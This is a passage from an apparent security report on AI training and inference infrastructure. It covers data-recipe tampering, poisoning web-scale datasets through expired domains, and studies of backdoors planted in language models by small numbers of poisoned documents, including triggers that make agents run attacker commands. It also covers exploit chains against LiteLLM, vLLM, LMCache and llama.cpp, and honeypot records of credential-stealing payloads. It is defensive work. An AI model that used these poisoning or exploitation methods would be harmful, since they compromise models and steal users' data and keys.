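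Patching is harder because the run has to stop. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run uses 8,000 GPUs and needs two hours to install a patch, test it and restart. Lumelsky and Elbaz put the cloud price of an NVIDIA A100 GPU at $3 to $4 an hour. At $3, stopping immediately after a checkpoint idles the GPUs for 16,000 GPU-hours, which costs $48,000. If the run saves a checkpoint every three hours, an emergency stop also loses an average of an hour and a half of work, which raises the average cost to $84,000.

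Planned weekly stops would therefore take up about 1% of a 90-day run and cost around $576,000. That is a lot to spend if most weeks have nothing urgent to fix. The team could instead prepare patches in advance and install them when the run stops for another reason, such as a hardware failure. This costs little extra, but the team can't predict when the next failure will happen.

The team can also swap in patched spare machines at each stop. With 1,000 machines and 40 spares, replacing every machine takes 25 stops. The spares cost money while they sit idle, and the run has to work with a mixture of old and new software. Some driver and library versions don't work together, or give slightly different numerical results, so the team should test the mixture on a small job first.

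If a flaw needs urgent attention but the team can't stop the training run to patch it, they can block network access to the vulnerable service. Closing a port at the firewall takes minutes and usually doesn't disrupt the training job. This was the main remedy for Ray before version 2.52.0, when there was no fixed version to install. However, the block may cut off researchers who use the port, and it doesn't stop an attacker who is already inside the network. Someone also has to record the flaw, or it may remain unpatched after the run ends.

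Many repairs don't require stopping the training job. A team can upgrade MLflow on its own server while the GPUs keep working, provided that the job can run for a few minutes without its tracker. An upgrade of LLaMA-Factory can wait for the next job if the current one has already loaded its adapter from a trusted source. Replacing a stolen Ray token is more disruptive because a cluster keeps the same token for as long as it runs, so the team has to restart it.

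## Checking data recipes

A training cluster can pass every scan and still produce a bad model if someone has tampered with the list of data it trains on. Grzelak and colleagues include data recipes among the things to scan but don't define the term. Here it means the files and code that determine a training set's sources, filters and proportions.

### What a recipe looks like

This invented recipe is for a language model that trains on a trillion tokens, the short pieces of text such a model reads.

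```yaml
recipe: general-english-v14
total_tokens: 1000000000000
sources:
  web_crawl:       {snapshot: 2026-05, sha256: 7d1f..., weight: 0.70}
  source_code:     {snapshot: 2026-04, sha256: c40a..., weight: 0.20}
  reference_books: {snapshot: 2025-12, sha256: 91be..., weight: 0.09}
  forum_archive:   {snapshot: 2026-03, sha256: 2ac8..., weight: 0.01}
filters:
  english_score_at_least: 0.65
  quality_score_at_least: 0.40
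deduplication:
  remove_if_similarity_above: 0.80
curation_tool: sha256:e55b...
```

Each weight is the share of the training text that comes from that source. The filters remove text that is probably not English or scores badly for quality, and deduplication removes near-copies. The snapshot dates and hashes pin each source to one exact version, and the last line pins the version of the program that applies the filters.

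In practice, some of a recipe's choices are often made outside its main file, in scripts, notebooks or the settings of a training job. The scan has to cover those too, because a filter threshold in a notebook affects the model as much as one in the main file.

### What a scanner can check

| What to check | How | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing of recipe files | Search the code for functions that can build any Python object from a settings file | Someone who can edit a recipe can run commands |
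| Dataset loaders | Look for loaders that download and run code along with the data | The dataset's publisher can run commands on the machine |
| Passwords and keys | Run the ordinary secret scanner on recipes | A reader of the recipe can get into the data store |
| Source addresses | Look up each domain and when it last changed hands | A new owner can replace the data |
| Versions and hashes | Reject any source that lacks them, and test that the downloader checks the hashes | The data can change without anyone noticing |
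| Edits | Compare the recipe each job uses with the last approved version | A job can run on a recipe nobody reviewed |
| Write access | List everyone who can change the recipe, the hashes or the filter code | One stolen account can change all three |

Parsing is the easiest of these to overlook because a settings file looks harmless. The example is in YAML, a common settings format that lets a file label a value as a particular kind of object. PyYAML, a Python library for reading YAML, has a safe loader that builds only simple values such as text and numbers, and an unsafe one that can build almost any Python object. With the unsafe loader, a malicious recipe can run code, much as a malicious pickle file can. Switching to the safe loader is usually a one-line change.

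Dataset loaders have a similar problem because some public datasets come with a Python script that fetches and arranges the data, and older versions of Hugging Face's `datasets` library can run it. Version 4.0 dropped support for these scripts, so the scanner should look for earlier versions and for code that allows the scripts to run.

Nobody can review every change to a dataset with billions of entries, but a recipe is short enough to review like code. The review only helps if the training job uses the reviewed file. A researcher may start a job from a private copy with unreviewed changes, so the job should compare its recipe's hash with that of the approved recipe and stop if they differ.

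### Curation tools

Organisations use curation tools to filter, label and add training data. Grzelak and colleagues want these tools listed in the central inventory, including those for entering data by hand. They consider in-house tools especially exposed because such tools often have weak security.

An engineer might build a labelling page for five colleagues and leave out the login. If 200 contractors later use the page, anyone who finds its address may be able to change labels. A scanner should treat the page like any other web application and check its login, its dependencies and who can reach it. Grzelak and colleagues also advise limiting access to essential staff, which they expect to prevent much theft and misuse, though they give no figures.

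Scanning won't catch a contractor who logs in properly and mislabels images on purpose. Google counts this as direct poisoning and warns that a bug in an automatic labeller can do similar damage. A team can catch both by slipping in items with known answers and checking how people and programs label them. It can also track how much each filter removes. If a quality filter normally rejects 60% of pages and one day rejects 20%, someone should find out why before training starts.

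### Why pinning matters

Many image datasets are just lists of web addresses and captions, because copying the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Two teams that use the same list at different times can therefore get different data.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined CC3M, a list of 3.3 million captioned images, by comparing the images first downloaded in 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million, a third of the original set, were exactly the same files.

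The images listed in a dataset can also change quickly. Of the about 408 million images listed in LAION-400M, 175 million had changed noticeably within about five months of its release.

Most of these changes were probably harmless, such as a website resizing its pictures. But a hash check can't distinguish a resized picture from a malicious one, so a strict check would discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million surviving CC3M images. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a malicious image that still matches. Saving a copy of the data and pinning that copy is better where the law and the budget allow.

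### Buying expired domains

A domain name expires when its owner stops paying for it. If a dataset lists images on an expired domain, an attacker can buy the domain and put different images at the old addresses. Anyone who then downloads the dataset gets the attacker's images with the original captions.

Carlini and colleagues found that this was cheap. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M, a larger dataset. With $1,000, the shares rose to at least 0.05% and 0.10% respectively. COYO-700M was already this exposed on the day of its release, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to collect.

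Such small shares can be enough to make a model misclassify an image. In a private test, the researchers replaced 1,000 of LAION-400M's images, or 0.00025%, and trained a model on the altered dataset. The model misclassified a picture of their choice 60% of the time. They had picked images with suitable captions, from domains they could have bought for $1,000 in total, so replacing 1,000 random images would probably have had less effect.

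The researchers also bought a few of the expired domains and recorded who requested images, without serving any. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack on CC3M or LAION-400M. The closest case they found was a domain whose new owner served an advertisement in place of every image.

After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, added hashes of their images. The popular download tool img2dataset gained an option to check these hashes. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared still had no hashes when the researchers updated it.

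Publishing hashes doesn't help if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. A scan should therefore give the downloader a file with the wrong hash and see whether it rejects the file.

A failed lookup suggests that a domain may be for sale, but a domain that an attacker has already bought will respond normally. The scanner should therefore also flag any domain that has changed hands since the dataset's release.

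### How a small edit changes the mix

An attacker who can edit the recipe may not need to change any data. The average number of times a model sees each document in a source is:

**times seen = weight × total tokens ÷ tokens in the source**

Suppose the forum archive in the example contains 2 billion tokens. Its weight of 0.01 gives it 10 billion tokens of the training run, so the model trains on each post five times. If someone raises the weight to 0.05 and lowers the web crawl's from 0.70 to 0.66 to keep the total at 1, the model trains on each post 25 times, while the web crawl's share shrinks by less than 6%.

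Hash checks don't catch a change to the recipe's weights, because the data is the same. Checking that the weights add up to 1 doesn't catch it either if the new weights still do. A more useful check is to calculate how many times training will use each source after every edit, and require a second reviewer if any figure changes by more than, say, half. This would also catch someone swapping in a much smaller source at the same weight.

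### What a hash can't show

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash. If the file already contained poisoned data then, the hash will still match.

For example, many training sets use Wikipedia's regular snapshots. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before then keeps the bad version, and pinning that snapshot would preserve it. The timing of these snapshots was predictable when Carlini and colleagues studied them. They estimated that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, without accounting for defences such as blocking the attacker's accounts.

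The researchers calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes before finalising a snapshot would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

Bad content can also persist in a data source. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding material from a network of pro-Kremlin propaganda sites in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets draw on. A team could confirm the hash of every file it downloads from the archive and still train on the propaganda.

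### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how much poisoned text it takes to plant a backdoor. Earlier work had mostly measured this as a percentage of the training data, which implied an attacker would need far more text to poison a large model than a small one.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They randomly mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

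The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The result undermines the idea that a huge dataset dilutes a small amount of poison until it's harmless. But the 250 documents only made models produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The researchers didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

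Raising a source's weight could help an attacker who has planted fewer than 250 documents in it, because the model would train on each one more often. The study used separately generated documents, so it doesn't show whether repeating the same documents works as well.

### Later evidence on poisoning

Planting the documents takes more work than writing them, because most web text never reaches a training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often comments planted on public web pages would reach one. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 72% of planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the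 data, which is feasible with automation. The estimate uses one public set of filters, and a company's own filters may remove more or less.

Some backdoors do survive post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that three of the four attacks they tried persisted when poison made up 0.1% of the data. The gibberish attack persisted at 0.001%, about six times the share in the 13-billion-parameter test.

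Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour: an AI agent running an attacker's command. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, or roughly 500,000 short documents, and then put the models through clean post-training. With one kind of trigger, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts. With another kind, the figure was about 11%. In a single training run with that weaker trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it was 1.4%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

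The evidence on larger models is mixed. In Hu and colleagues' tests, backdoors worked better in larger models. But Graf and colleagues trained models to favour one brand over another and found that larger ones kept less of the bias after post-training. The two studies tested different behaviours, and all the models were small by current standards, so neither result is strong evidence about the largest ones. A security team shouldn't treat 250 as a safe limit or as proof that any attack will work.

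### Filters and backdoor tests

Filters that remove unusual text can miss poisoned examples that read naturally. A common filter removes the texts with the highest perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested this filter with a threshold that wrongly removed 5% of clean examples. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. Removing unusually predictable text might have worked better on these datasets, but a defender wouldn't know that in advance.

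More specialised filters do better. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for data that combines images and text, caught 98.4% of the poison on average across 19 test datasets and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean data. If it worked equally well on web text, it would miss about four of 250 poisoned documents. An attacker could respond by planting 16,000, of which it would miss about 250. The filter would also discard 5.4 million documents from a clean set of 100 million. *GradSentry* (2026) instead examines how each example would change the model's weights, but its tests covered only fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller.

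Defenders can also test the finished model, which is their only option if the training data is no longer available. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 models with backdoors and found no method that reliably exposed all of them. Their best method tried about 24,000 possible triggers and found the real one wherever the backdoor worked well, but they had put the real trigger on the list, which a defender usually couldn't do. They also found that poisoned models often became easier to talk out of their safety rules in general, which can be a warning sign.

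### Provenance and signing

Since filters miss some poisoned data, organisations also need to know where their data came from. Grzelak and colleagues recommend keeping tamper-evident metadata about each dataset's source and contents, which they call provenance. They also recommend that organisations record how much they trust each dataset.

Google distinguishes provenance from lineage, which is a record of the datasets, the changes made to them and the resulting models. Provenance adds details of the machines and software involved, and cryptographic signatures on the inputs and outputs.

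| Safeguard | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash | Whether the data was clean at that time |
| Signature | Someone with a particular key signed this exact file | Whether the signer checked the data, or had stolen the key |
| Provenance record | Which sources, tools and steps produced the dataset | Whether the sources were honest |
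| Public log | Everyone gets the same list of data and hashes | Whether the listed data is safe |

A hash gives little protection if an attacker can change both the data and the recorded hash. Signing the recipe and its hashes solves this, provided the people who can edit the recipe can't use the signing key on their own. The training job should check the signature before it reads any data. Grzelak and colleagues suggest signing models with Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools. A team can sign a recipe the same way, because a signature can cover any file.

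Carlini and colleagues proposed the public log, basing it on the logs that browsers use to catch fraudulent website certificates. It would reveal if a dataset maintainer, or someone who had broken into the maintainer's systems, gave one victim a different list from everyone else.

Provenance records, like a model's bill of materials, help most after someone discovers a problem. Suppose a team learns that the March snapshot of the forum archive contained planted posts. The team can search the records to find the three recipes that used the snapshot and the seven checkpoints trained from them. It can then rebuild the datasets without the archive and decide which models to test or retrain. Without the records, it would have to suspect every model trained since March.

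## How attackers break into inference environments

Once training ends, the organisation has to run the model on servers that accept requests from strangers. An attacker who wants the model or the machines it runs on can send requests like anyone else.

### The path of a request

When someone asks a company's chatbot to describe a photo, the request first reaches a gateway, which checks the user's key and picks a model. The gateway passes the request to an inference server, which turns the text and photo into numbers for the model. The server may check a cache for results it has already calculated for the same opening text. If the model is too big for one machine, the server splits the work among several. These programs usually run in containers and reach the GPUs through a driver.

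A program trusts its input if it acts on it without checking it. Each part of an inference environment tends to trust something different.

| Part | What it does | What it often trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Checks keys and forwards requests to models | People with a valid key to use only the features meant for them |
| Inference server | Prepares the input, runs the model and returns the output | The gateway to turn strangers away, and files to be a reasonable size once unpacked |
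| Cache | Stores intermediate results for reuse | Any program that can connect to it |
| Worker machines | Do part of the calculation each | Instructions about where to read and write in memory |
| Container | Separates a program from others on the same machine | The host's operating system and the tools that start containers |
| GPU driver | Passes work from programs to the GPU | Commands from every container with GPU access, unless its own checks reject them |

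The cache and the workers often require no login. An attacker who can run one command on the gateway can usually connect to both over the internal network. The model's output is also untrusted input to any software that parses it, as in the LangChain case.

### What attackers can gain

The inference server has to read the model's weights, so anyone who can run commands with the server's permissions can copy them. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer that in about 19 minutes.

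Attackers can also record users' prompts and the model's answers as they pass through the gateway or server, and may be able to get them from the cache too. In October 2026, a GitHub user alleged that LMCache, a popular cache for inference servers, gave anyone who connected to it access to different customers' cached data. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported the claim a day later, before LMCache's maintainers had confirmed it.

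Gateways attract attackers because they hold keys for paid services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Some are very easy to enter because they accept the example admin key, "sk-1234". According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026), Wiz could use such gateways to reach provider keys and, in tests, cloud accounts.

The attacker behind the poisoned LiteLLM release of October 2026 was trying out stolen Amazon credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the attacker was checking which of Amazon's AI models each account could use. The victim pays for whatever an attacker runs on a stolen account. An attacker who controls the GPUs themselves can mine cryptocurrency on them or run models for free.

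Attackers can also change a model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) describes how researchers used DNS rebinding, the browser trick that also worked against Ray, to reach an Ollama server, then persistently changed a model's behaviour. Users would have no obvious reason to suspect the server, because it would keep answering.

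### Two flaws that opened LiteLLM gateways

LiteLLM can connect models to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. Some MCP tools run as programs on the gateway's machine, so their settings include the command that starts them. LiteLLM let users test a tool before saving it, and the test ran whatever command the settings contained.

Only administrators could save a tool, but anyone with a valid key could test one. GCVE's *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026), which carries LiteLLM's advisory of 25 April, explains that the command ran with the same rights as the gateway. A company might give hundreds of employees a key just to chat with a model, and any of them could have used it to run such a command.

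This flaw is CVE-2026-42271. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) gives it a severity score of 8.7 and lists versions from 1.74.2 up to but not including 1.83.7 as affected. Version 1.83.7 limits the tests to administrators. For teams that can't upgrade right away, Safety's *LiteLLM* (2026) suggests blocking the two test addresses at a reverse proxy, a server that filters requests before they reach the gateway.

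An attacker still needed a key, but CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in Starlette, could remove that requirement. Starlette is a Python web framework that LiteLLM, vLLM and many other AI tools depend on. ylk1 reports in *BadHost* that the security firm X41 D-Sec discovered the flaw during a sponsored audit.

A web request names the website in its Host header and gives the page's path separately. Starlette joined the two into a full address, and LiteLLM's login check read the path from that address. One unexpected character in the Host header could make the check read the wrong path. LiteLLM could then apply one page's rules while serving another page, such as a management page that should have required a login.

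Tenable's *CVE-2026-48710* lists Starlette 1.0.1 as the fix. That version ignores invalid Host headers. LiteLLM fixed its gateway in version 1.84.0, so a team that stopped upgrading at 1.83.7 patched only the command flaw.

The Starlette flaw has an official score of 6.5, which SecWest's *BadHost* considers far too low given how many AI tools the flaw reaches. But Docker's *CVE-2026-49468*, which carries LiteLLM's advisory, states that most LiteLLM deployments aren't affected, because something in front of the gateway, such as a reverse proxy with a list of permitted names, blocks the attack. Both positions are reasonable, because Starlette's score can't reflect what every program built on it does or what each owner has put in front of that program.

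The same mistake has one CVE number for Starlette and another for LiteLLM. A team that searches its inventory only for LiteLLM's number, CVE-2026-49468, could miss a vLLM server with an old copy of Starlette.

Bifrost, another gateway, had a problem similar to LiteLLM's. The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026) describes a flaw (CVE-2026-90898) that lets attackers run commands if the owner has turned off the management login. Bifrost's developers have fixed it.

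### Small files that fill vLLM's memory

An image can take up much more memory when opened than its file size suggests. A plain white image of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels needs 7.5 gigabytes of memory at three bytes per pixel, but can compress to less than 10 megabytes. Pillow, the library that vLLM uses to open images, normally rejects images that are too large.

*vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) explains how vLLM lost this protection. Its code for Nemotron-VL, a family of models that read images, changed Pillow's limit for the whole program. Without logging in, anyone who could send an image through that code could make the server run out of memory and crash. A server that has never loaded a Nemotron-VL model is probably safe.

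The flaw, CVE-2026-116177, has a severity score of 7.5. It lets an attacker stop the service but not read data or run code. Ferris argues that the score understates the harm because GPU servers are expensive to restart. The attacker can also send the image again as soon as the server is back.

The flaw affects vLLM versions 0.10.2 through 0.24.x, and version 0.25.0 fixes it. Ferris wrote on 26 October 2026 that vLLM had released the fix that week, but this is almost certainly wrong, because The Hacker News dates the later version 0.30.0 to 22 September. Teams that upgrade regularly had probably installed the fix before they heard of the flaw.

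vLLM had a similar problem with sound. It rejected audio uploads larger than 25 megabytes but didn't limit their size after decoding. Corgea's *vLLM* describes a 25-megabyte file that expanded to about 14.9 gigabytes, nearly 600 times its original size. A size limit at the gateway would not have stopped it, because the gateway sees only the compressed file.

Media files could also help attackers run code on a server, which is worse than crashing it. NixOS lists an older vLLM flaw, with a severity score of 9.8, in which the server answered an invalid image with an error message that revealed a memory address. Operating systems load programs at random addresses so that attackers can't easily predict where they are in memory. The leak reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. An attacker could then run code by combining the leak with a memory bug in an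 image-decoding library. Version 0.14.1 fixes the flaw.

### LMCache's unchecked messages

LMCache can run as a separate server that several inference servers share. They send it messages over the network, and one type of message contains data in pickle, a format that can run code when loaded. LMCache loaded this data while reading the message, before checking the message's type. It also required no login, so anyone who could reach the server could run commands on it with a single message.

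The security firm JFrog disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, on 7 October 2026, when there was no fix. Its severity score was 9.8. By default, LMCache accepts connections only from its own machine, so outsiders can't reach it. Sharing the cache with inference servers on other machines requires opening it to the network. LMCache's own Kubernetes example opened it on every network interface, and its official container images ran the program as root, the account with full administrator rights.

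OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) shows that a fix was available by 16 October. Version 0.5.6 replaces pickle with a format that allows only certain types of data, and the official containers no longer run as root. The new version also changes the message format, so a team will probably have to upgrade the cache at the same time as the servers that use it.

A firewall reduces the risk on older versions, but any machine it lets through can still run commands on the cache. The Hacker News reports that JFrog gave no way to tell whether someone had already attacked a server. A team that left the cache open to strangers should therefore treat its keys as stolen.

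Other inference software has contained almost the same mistake. Meta removed it from its own software in October 2024, but Oligo Security later found that other developers had repeated the pattern. BeyondMachines lists vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and several others as affected. In 2026, Orca Security reported two such flaws in SGLang, another inference server, that let strangers run code if certain features were open to the network.

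CVE matching finds these flaws one product at a time, after someone has reported each of them. A code scan could look for any place where a program loads pickle data from a network message. This is a good rule to add for in-house inference code, which will never have a CVE number.

### A skipped check in llama.cpp

llama.cpp can split a model across several machines. Each extra machine runs a small worker program, the RPC server, which follows instructions such as copying a table of numbers from one place in memory to another. Before copying, the worker should check that the destination is inside the memory set aside for the model.

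CVE-2026-137567 lets an attacker bypass this check with an empty table. Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the worker skipped the check if the destination table had no elements, but still copied the data. The worker also gives the addresses of its memory areas to anyone who requests them. An attacker could therefore choose an address outside those areas and overwrite the data there, which can crash the worker or make it run the attacker's code.

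The worker program has no login, so the attacker only has to reach its port, normally 50052. Builds b11450 through b12657 are vulnerable. llama.cpp's developers released the fix, build b12658, on 24 November 2026, two days before the security firm VulnCheck published the flaw. Faisal rates the severity 9.8, while ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) lists 9.3 under a newer version of the scoring system.

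Most people who use llama.cpp run it on one machine and never start the RPC server, so the flaw doesn't affect them. A version check alone would still flag their machines. The scan should also look for a running RPC server and check which machines can connect to it.

The project's documentation already described this feature as "fragile and insecure" and warned people not to run it on an open network. This resembles Anyscale's defence of Ray, but llama.cpp's developers also fixed the flaw. The fix doesn't add a login, and Faisal reports that this was the third critical flaw in the component in about five weeks, so it is still important to keep strangers away from the port after upgrading.

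### Escaping from the container

An attacker who runs code in an inference server is usually still inside its container. The container shares the host machine's kernel, the core of the operating system, and the kernel keeps containers apart. A flaw in the kernel, or in the tools that start the container, can let the attacker escape the container.

In July 2025, Wiz published a flaw of this kind in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit (CVE-2025-23266), which gives containers access to GPUs. The toolkit ran a helper program on the host as root each time it started a container. The helper accepted settings from the container's image, including one that tells Linux to load extra code before running a program. A malicious image could supply that code and take over the host. The flaw was most dangerous for cloud providers that run customers' images, but someone who had tampered with a company's own image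 could also have used it. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8.

A virtual machine is a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel, but it can still fail. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers read 127 gigabytes of a DigitalOcean host's memory from inside a virtual machine. The attack works on AMD hosts that let customers run one virtual machine inside another. On a shared host, that memory could include other customers' prompts and keys.

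Attackers can also escape a container through the GPU driver, because part of the driver runs in the host's kernel and accepts commands from containers. If a command makes the driver write outside its own memory, a program with few privileges may gain many more. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA、「Jetson Linux」「IGX OS」の複数脆弱性に対処* (2026) describes a flaw of this general type, one of ten that NVIDIA disclosed on 24 November. Those flaws affect small computers for robots and industrial machines, so they don't show that data-centre drivers have the same problem.

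### Which flaws attackers have used

Attackers have used both LiteLLM flaws. The other three main examples come from security research, and no known attacks have used them.

| Flaw | Severity | Public by | Fixed in | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42271, LiteLLM | 8.7 | 25 April 2026 | 1.83.7 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-48710, Starlette | 6.5 | June 2026 | Starlette 1.0.1, LiteLLM 1.84.0 | Yes |
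| CVE-2026-116177, vLLM | 7.5 | 26 October 2026 | 0.25.0 | None |
| CVE-2026-105192, LMCache | 9.8 | 7 October 2026 | 0.5.6 | None |
| CVE-2026-137567, llama.cpp | 9.8 | 26 November 2026 | b12658 | None |

There are known attacks on the flaw with the lowest score but none on the two with the highest. This may be partly because the LiteLLM flaws became public months earlier. Gateways are also more likely to be exposed to the internet than caches or worker machines.

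In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) describe three break-ins that Microsoft investigated. The attackers targeted a LiteLLM gateway; a RAGFlow system, which lets a model answer questions from a company's documents; and a Kestra system, which automates sequences of tasks. They got in by different routes, but each time they wanted credentials, lasting access and computing power they could turn into money. Microsoft says such systems attract attackers because they hold so many credentials and privileges in one place.

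Capstone Technologies Group's *LiteLLM Gateway Flaws Let Attackers Deploy XMRig on AI Infrastructure* reports that the attackers used both flaws, stole keys and installed XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency. A miner is fairly easy to notice because it keeps the processors busy, but copying a key is quick and leaves the machine running normally. A team that finds a miner on a gateway should therefore remove it and replace every key the gateway held.

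Three cases can't show how common such attacks are. Decoy servers give a somewhat broader view, because nobody has a legitimate reason to contact them. Wiz ran decoys that imitated LiteLLM and MCP servers. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the decoys attracted attempts to run commands, steal credentials, mine cryptocurrency and inject prompts.

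### What the InferD decoy recorded

Hammouchi and Lenzini built InferD, a decoy that imitates 14 AI services, including Ollama, vLLM, LiteLLM and OpenAI's interface. It contains no model and doesn't run anything it receives. It answers each request with a prewritten reply and records what the sender was trying to do. A firewall rule stops the decoy from opening connections to other machines, so attackers can't use it to attack them.

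The decoy ran on one server for eight weeks between May and July 2026. The first probes arrived within hours, although nobody had advertised the server. It received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses in 61 countries. Most of this was probably just people and programs looking around, since 71% of the addresses sent a single request and 64% of all requests were for either the list of models or the front page.

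The most serious activity came from three addresses, which sent 601 requests to the imitation LiteLLM gateway. Each request contained a hidden program for stealing credentials and used LiteLLM's functions for testing MCP tools. Hammouchi and Lenzini don't connect the requests to a CVE, but the function names match those in CVE-2026-42271, which LiteLLM had published on 25 April.

If the attacker had a key or a way around the login on a real gateway with that flaw, the program would have started by reading the settings of every running process. It would have looked for about 80 names often given to settings that hold keys, and for strings that start like particular companies' keys. It would then have tried to get the machine's cloud credentials and use them to open the organisation's password stores. A second version arrived three days later, so someone was evidently still developing the program.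 This version could also collect credentials from Microsoft's cloud and search Kubernetes clusters.

Requests from all three addresses carried the same unusual software name, which suggests a shared tool but not necessarily one attacker. None of the addresses belonged to the well-known research scanners that Hammouchi and Lenzini checked for. The decoy may have missed more careful attackers because it answers in milliseconds, where a real model would take seconds, and fails any question that requires reasoning.

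The program would have returned the stolen keys in its reply to the request, disguised as a tool description. An alarm for unexpected outgoing connections would not have gone off, because the reply would have used the connection the attacker had opened. To catch this, a team has to inspect what its gateway sends back or notice that the gateway has started a program it doesn't normally run.

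## Checking an inference environment from outside and inside

An outside check tests what a stranger on the internet can reach, while an inside check covers how each machine is set up and what an attacker who got into it could do next. An inference environment needs both, because settings that look correct on a machine may not protect it if a firewall rule or load balancer exposes it to the internet.

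### How many model servers are open

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, counted 320,102 publicly reachable services running 15 kinds of AI software. They found these by searching FOFA, an index of internet-connected machines, for each program's usual port, page title and similar details. On 20 April 2025, Ollama made up almost half of the services. Over 40% of the services used unencrypted HTTP, so anyone who can watch the traffic can read the prompts and any keys sent with them.

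The researchers then sent requests without credentials to a sample of most kinds of service. These are some of the results.

| Software | Services found | Sample | Answered without credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 80% |
| Open WebUI, a chat page for models | 37,242 | 381 | 0.5% |
| Jupyter | 24,531 | 379 | 14% |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 3% |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 353 | 10% |

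Scaling up Hou and colleagues' samples gives about 133,000 open services, or 43% of all services of the 13 kinds they tested, though they give no overall rate themselves. About 94% of the open services are Ollama.

This estimate is rough. A failed request may mean that the server requires a login, or only that the researchers requested a page it doesn't have. Some services are also near-copies of each other. More than 6,000 shared one domain name and two internet addresses. The researchers attribute this to automated hosting, though decoy servers could look much the same.

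*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a newer, far smaller count by Mysterium VPN, which found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them with an HTTP authentication gate. As a VPN company, Mysterium has a commercial interest in people worrying about exposed systems. The other 98% weren't necessarily open to strangers, because a system without such a gate can still restrict access. An HTTP gate normally refuses a request before showing anything, whereas Open WebUI shows everyone a login page, and vLLM can require a key for the model while leaving some other pages open.

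The counts also differ because researchers look for different software over different periods. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) reports the number its scanner found in February. The Biggish's *175,000 open source AI deployments exposed globally* describes a 293-day study by SentinelLABS and Censys. A long study includes servers that were online for only part of it. If 12,000 are online at any time and each keeps its address for about three weeks, a 293-day study would count roughly 175,000. Study length can't explain why Hou and colleagues found so many Ollama services in one search, although a search index may include servers that have since gone offline.

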